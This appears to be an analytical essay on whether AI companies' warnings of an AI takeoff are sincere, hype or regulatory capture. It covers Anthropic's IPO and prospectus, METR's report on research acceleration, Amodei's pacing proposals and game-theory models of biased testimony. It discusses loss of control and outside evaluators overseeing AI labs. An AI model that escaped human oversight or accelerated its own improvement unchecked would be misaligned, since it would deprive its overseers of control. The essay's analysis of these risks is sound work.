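The theory that the warnings are advertising assumes that an AI capable of ending the world must also be able to do a company's accounts. *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (Karpf, 2026) cites the financial columnist Matt Levine, who repeatedly points out that Sam Altman's version of the warning makes a very good sales pitch.

Anthropic also had shares to sell. It listed on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, ten weeks after Amodei's essay and two weeks after METR's report on its acceleration. The company raised $81.3 billion, the most in any initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares sold for $83, opened at $111.50 and briefly reached $114.99, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion. They closed at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17%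 above IPO price*). Each dollar on the share price is worth at least $17 billion to the owners, so they have a lot to gain or lose from even a small change in what investors believe about self-improvement.

Salvaggio discusses the claims about self-improvement alongside the planned valuation of $1.4 trillion and the redactions in METR's report. He says Anthropic commissioned the report, though Anthropic did not pay METR for it. The timing is a good reason to check the claims, but it is not evidence that they are false.

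His technical objections are more useful, because they would be just as strong if Anthropic had no shares to sell. He doubts that gains on tasks with checkable answers carry over to everything self-improvement requires. He also points out that the agents in a swarm are copies of one model and tend to settle on the same ideas, which he compares to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker.

Anthropic's share prospectus allows a partial test of the hype theory, because a company that thought talk of extinction would attract investors should have emphasised it there. The company did warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company thought the harm from a catastrophe might exceed what the insurance industry could cover. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway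 AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus.

The length of a company's risk section is a poor guide to sincerity or salesmanship. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and listing one that never materialises does them little harm. A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words and Meta's at 15,600, but the section from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, ran to 50,400.

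Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's filing closely and found that it played the danger down by mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound as much as possible like a normal business. He also concluded that Anthropic's core business plan was "closing the loop", his shorthand for recursive self-improvement, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals without it.

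If he is right, Anthropic emphasised to investors that AI will improve AI and gave much less space to the chance that this kills people. This fits a narrower version of the hype theory. Claims about capability help sell shares, and claims about danger probably don't, so the commercial motive gives more reason to doubt Amodei's "drastically faster" than his fear of losing control.

New shareholders will find it hard to make the founders pursue a higher share price. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority of the board. But Mowshowitz estimates the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. With commitments that large, the company has to keep investors interested even if they can't outvote the founders.

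### Distraction and capture

*AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (Bode, 2026) calls the coverage of AI doom a "misdirection" from the deadlier problem that regulators meant to protect the public no longer function. This is mainly a complaint about the press, and it could be correct even if every warning were sincere. It is weaker as a theory of Amodei's motive, because his essay also covers cyberattacks and economic disruption, and one of his two reasons for slowing down is something AI agents had already done.

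A more serious charge is regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they were meant to restrain. Critics from very different political camps make this charge. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, argues that letting AI's builders decide how the public governs them is a more immediate danger than the machines. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), published by the libertarian magazine Reason, blames fear of superintelligence for decisions that concentrate AI in fewer hands and make it less transparent.

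Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei means what he says. But he finds that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what the government would make its rivals do. He also notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is true for the leading company, because a limit on the rate of progress would tend to keep companies in their current order. A strict limit on how much a company could improve its models at once would have blocked Gemini 4 Argon, the model with which Google caught up with OpenAI in September. Lawmakers could avoid protecting the leader by limiting only models beyond the existing frontier, which would have allowed Argon.

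Embedded evaluators would be a much weaker barrier. Ten evaluators at $400,000 each, roughly what Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise for entry-level staff, would cost $4 million a year. That could bankrupt a start-up, but Amodei's proposal covers only frontier companies, and the amount is trivial for a company with $16.8 billion in quarterly revenue.

Legum makes nearly the opposite complaint, calling Amodei's remedies "relatively toothless" and finding no substantial sign that Anthropic is slowing its own development. Weak rules can't shut out many rivals, but they could still help the industry by taking the place of stricter ones, which is probably the best version of the capture theory. The November proposals fit that theory less well, because an enforceable limit on full self-improvement would restrain Anthropic's own business plan. Until legislators write a number into such a limit,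 however, supporting it commits the company to very little.

Huang is partly right to complain that the companies want relief from existing laws, since Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination would need government support. But Amodei also wants governments to impose new duties, so Huang is wrong to say the companies are not "asking for more laws".

### Alexander's rebuttal

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the stories about hype, distraction and capture "clearly false". He argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

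To support the first argument, Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio both became campaigners in 2023, Hinton after leaving Google. Alexander adds that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

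This is strong evidence that companies did not invent the fear. It is much weaker evidence of a takeoff, because the researchers were giving their views on AI risk, and they gave them two years before anyone had measured an acceleration at Anthropic. Someone can also believe that AI will be very dangerous but expect it to arrive very slowly.

Karpf would dispute how independent the experts are. He says almost the whole AI safety community belongs to the Rationalist movement, an online community devoted to clear thinking that he regards as close to a cult, and that its members have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. He thinks they are sincere but mistaken, and that marketing hype is a by-product of their warnings. His description may be harsh, but people who learned their views from the same essays and friends do not confirm those views independently. Agreement among Amodei,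 Paul Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo therefore counts for less. The criticism applies much less to Hinton and Bengio, who were famous scientists long before they took up AI safety, and it hardly explains the answers of several hundred conference authors.

Alexander's second argument is very good in Amodei's case. In October 2013, when he did not work in technology, Amodei discussed with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others how to prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity. The transcript runs to 62 pages. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he worried on a podcast about an arms race between developers and hoped they could be made to cooperate. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of laboratories working with an international body similar to NATO. According to Hedley, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money.

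A share sale in 2026 can't explain what Amodei believed in 2013. It might explain when he speaks, which facts he emphasises and what laws he proposes. The record covers his worry about AI, but his claim that progress sped up last summer is new and needs its own evidence. The argument also doesn't extend to every executive. Hong notes that Altman took up the call for a slowdown after arguing that regulation would hinder AI companies, and Karpf does not credit Altman or Musk with the sincerity he sees in Amodei.

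The argument that the plots would be stupid is harder to assess, because companies do stupid things. Frightening the government is certainly risky. In June the Commerce Department took Anthropic's two best models off the market for nineteen days. The government also labeled Anthropic a national security risk because it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Nolan reports that the company warned investors the dispute could drive customers away. That dispute shows that Anthropic will sometimes risk its business for a principle. But it was about how the military could use Claude, not about warnings of a takeoff, so it is little evidence of how much the warnings hurt the company.

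On the other hand, Anthropic told investors its product might end humanity, then completed the largest share sale in history. The warnings may have harmed its business, but they did not stop investors from buying. Alexander's case is strong against a deliberate plot but much weaker against Karpf's view, which doesn't require one, because people can believe a warning, repeat it for years and still profit from it.

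Dozens of employees have left AI companies over safety, and some of them risked or gave up money to do so. Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he thought refusing could cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander thinks Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. Karpf expected Coxon to find another well-paid job within a week, this time in AI safety. Even so, giving up money is better evidence of belief than an essay by a chief executive. It doesn't show that the belief is true, since people have given up more for ideas that turned out to be wrong.

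### Believers who oppose rules and sceptics who want them

Motive doesn't determine what people say about takeoff. Supporters of regulation have a reason to announce one and opponents have a reason to deny it, but both groups include people who affirm a takeoff and people who deny one.

| | Wants AI development slowed or strictly regulated | Opposes most new rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinks a takeoff has begun or is near** | Amodei, Christiano | OpenAI's leaders in 2025 |
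| **Doubts it** | Karpf, Greenwood | Sacks in 2025 |

Karpf does not expect superintelligence to kill anyone, but he wants to slow the industry down through local fights over data centres. He distrusts voluntary pledges, and he does not trust the present administration to regulate AI. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines drone safety being run by people who worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into humans. Greenwood would rather have the AI equivalent of experienced aviation experts regulate AI, following the slow and boring procedures that governments used for drones.

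The top right corner is the strangest, because people there expect something enormous and still want to go faster. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says they reason that powerful AI is dangerous, that they are the good guys, and that they should therefore build it before the bad guys do. Buterin finds a gentler version of this in Alexander's writing. Alexander wants to keep open the option of having the more careful companies accelerate as fast as they can, use their lead to make the result safe, and release it at the last possible moment. Buterin thinks the two plans are basically the same.

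Talk of a takeoff may also benefit AI companies in a way that the usual accusations leave out. If superintelligence is coming soon whatever anyone does, a company can justify building it as a public service. Amodei rejects this reading of his strategy. He says his "race to the top" means setting an example that others copy, though he admits that the example works better if his company is in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

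### What a motive can prove

Showing that someone has a motive for making an argument does not refute it. David Sacks argued in 2025 that a close race rules out a rapid takeoff, and anyone can test that claim without knowing what he owns. Likewise, METR's published trend line would have the same slope if Anthropic had never planned to sell shares.

When Huang says AI is under control, or Amodei says his company's research is speeding up, outsiders can't check most of what the speaker knows, so they have to rely partly on his testimony. How much they should rely on it depends on what he would have said if the facts had been different.

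We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much motive should count. Suppose a listener thinks a takeoff is as likely to be underway as not, and then hears someone deny it. The following figures are illustrative and do not describe any real person.

| Speaker | Chance of denying a takeoff if there is none | Chance of denying it if there is one | Listener's probability of no takeoff after a denial | The same if the speaker does not deny it |
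|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denies it almost regardless | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% | 33% |
| Responds to the facts | 0.60 | 0.10 | 86% | 31% |

The 51% is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), and the 86% is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10). The first speaker's denial is almost no evidence against a takeoff, because the speaker would very likely have made it either way. About 33 such people, each judging independently, would have to deny a takeoff to provide as much evidence as one denial from the second speaker. If they take their views from one another, even 33 would not be enough.

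A speaker's bias weakens a denial as evidence, so it moves a listener who started at 50% back toward that figure, but not past it. A denial is evidence of a takeoff only if the speaker is more likely to deny a takeoff when one is happening than when none is. That could happen if a company ignored the rumours until it had something to hide. If the chance of denial were 0.80 without a takeoff and 0.95 with one, a denial would lower the probability of no takeoff from 50% to 46%. A listener needs a specific reason to think a speaker behaves this way. Owning shares in chipmakers is not such a reason, though people often assume that someone who profits from denying a takeoff must be hiding one.

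The last column shows why statements against interest deserve attention. When the first speaker fails to deny a takeoff, the listener's probability of no takeoff falls from 50% to 33%, a far bigger change than a denial would have caused. The same calculation applies to people who gain from saying there is a takeoff. If a chief executive with shares to sell would announce one almost regardless of whether it was happening, the listener learns much less from the announcement than from an admission that progress had stalled.

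A speaker's record is the best available source for these probabilities. Amodei's record creates a difficulty for Alexander, who shows that Amodei was warning about AI in 2013 and 2017, when no takeoff was underway, and describes him at OpenAI as anxious to the point of paranoia. This is evidence that Amodei's warnings are sincere, but it also makes them less informative, since he was likely to warn whether or not a takeoff was underway. He did not call for a slowdown until 2026, however, and had rejected the idea for earlier models, so his change of mind is better evidence of a takeoff than his worry.

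People who accuse others of having a motive also have motives of their own. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups have promoted the claim that AI safety is a paid influence campaign. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups also spread warnings about AI, and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism. If both sides have funding, listeners should discount testimony from both and rely more on evidence they can check.

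### Cheap talk

The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out in 1982 how much a speaker with a stake in the outcome can convey when false claims carry no penalty and nobody can verify them. In their standard example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the speaker knows it. The listener wants to estimate it correctly, and the speaker wants the estimate to be too high by an amount b.

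For a takeoff, 0 could mean no acceleration and 1 a complete runaway. If the speaker's bias, b, is 0, the speaker can give the exact number. If b is 0.1, a precise number isn't credible, because the speaker would always want to add a little and the listener would know it. The speaker can then credibly send only one of two vague messages: "low", for anything below 0.3, and "high", for anything above it. If b is 0.02, the speaker can credibly distinguish five levels. Once b reaches 0.25, the listener learns nothing.

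So an interest in the outcome makes someone's words less precise but not worthless, and they lose most of that precision on the side the speaker favours. A speaker who wants the estimate to be 0.1 too low could credibly say "low" for anything up to 0.7. Within a few weeks, Anthropic made something like a vague low claim and a vague high one, with "not yet by a factor of 2" in its August risk report and "drastically faster" in Amodei's September essay. METR's figure of 1.97 is compatible with both phrases.

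Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that a speaker can sometimes be more credible in public than in private, because exaggerating for one audience causes trouble with the other. Anthropic's announcement on November 10 that it had met its threshold is a reasonable example. Investors might have welcomed the news and regulators might have worried about it, and both could read the same filing. The risk of lawsuits over a prospectus also gave Anthropic a reason not to exaggerate. The announcement therefore deserves more weight than Amodei's essay or the August wording, although Anthropic based it on expectations that outsiders can't examine.

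### When silence means something

In 1981 Paul Milgrom studied a different situation, in which a seller can't lie but can withhold evidence. Suppose the strength of a company's evidence that AI is speeding up its research lies between 0 and 100, and investors pay more for stronger evidence. If they assume a silent company's evidence is average, at 50, every company above 50 will publish. The silent ones then average 25, so every company above 25 will publish too. This continues until only the companies at the bottom stay silent, and investors learn to treat silence as a sign of weak evidence.

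Milgrom assumes that publishing does a company no harm. If publishing would help competitors and so hurt the company by the equivalent of 20 points, a model by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia (1983) implies that only companies above 40 will publish. Silent companies then average 20 instead of nearly 0. If the harm is 50 points or more, no company publishes and readers learn nothing from silence. Anthropic said it withheld the most informative parts of METR's assessment to avoid this kind of harm. If that is true, its decision is less evidence that those parts were weak than Milgrom's argument would suggest.

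Investors might suspect that the evidence Anthropic withholds is weaker than the company suggests, while regulators might suspect that it is stronger, since strong evidence of a takeoff would invite tighter rules. Because the company has reasons to hide either kind of evidence, readers can't tell from its silence which way the public picture is likely to be wrong.

An independent outside reviewer who reads the evidence can solve part of this problem. Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators would be independent. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines. But an evaluator who works in Anthropic's office for a fifth of what the employees there earn will sooner or later apply for a job at the company. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to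 stop.

METR's record so far is better than this comparison suggests, since it publicly criticised both the February and the August risk reports. But both criticisms implied that Anthropic had been too relaxed about its own acceleration, so they show that METR will contradict Anthropic when it thinks the company is understating the pace. A sceptic like Karpf would also want to see METR contradict a company that had overstated it.
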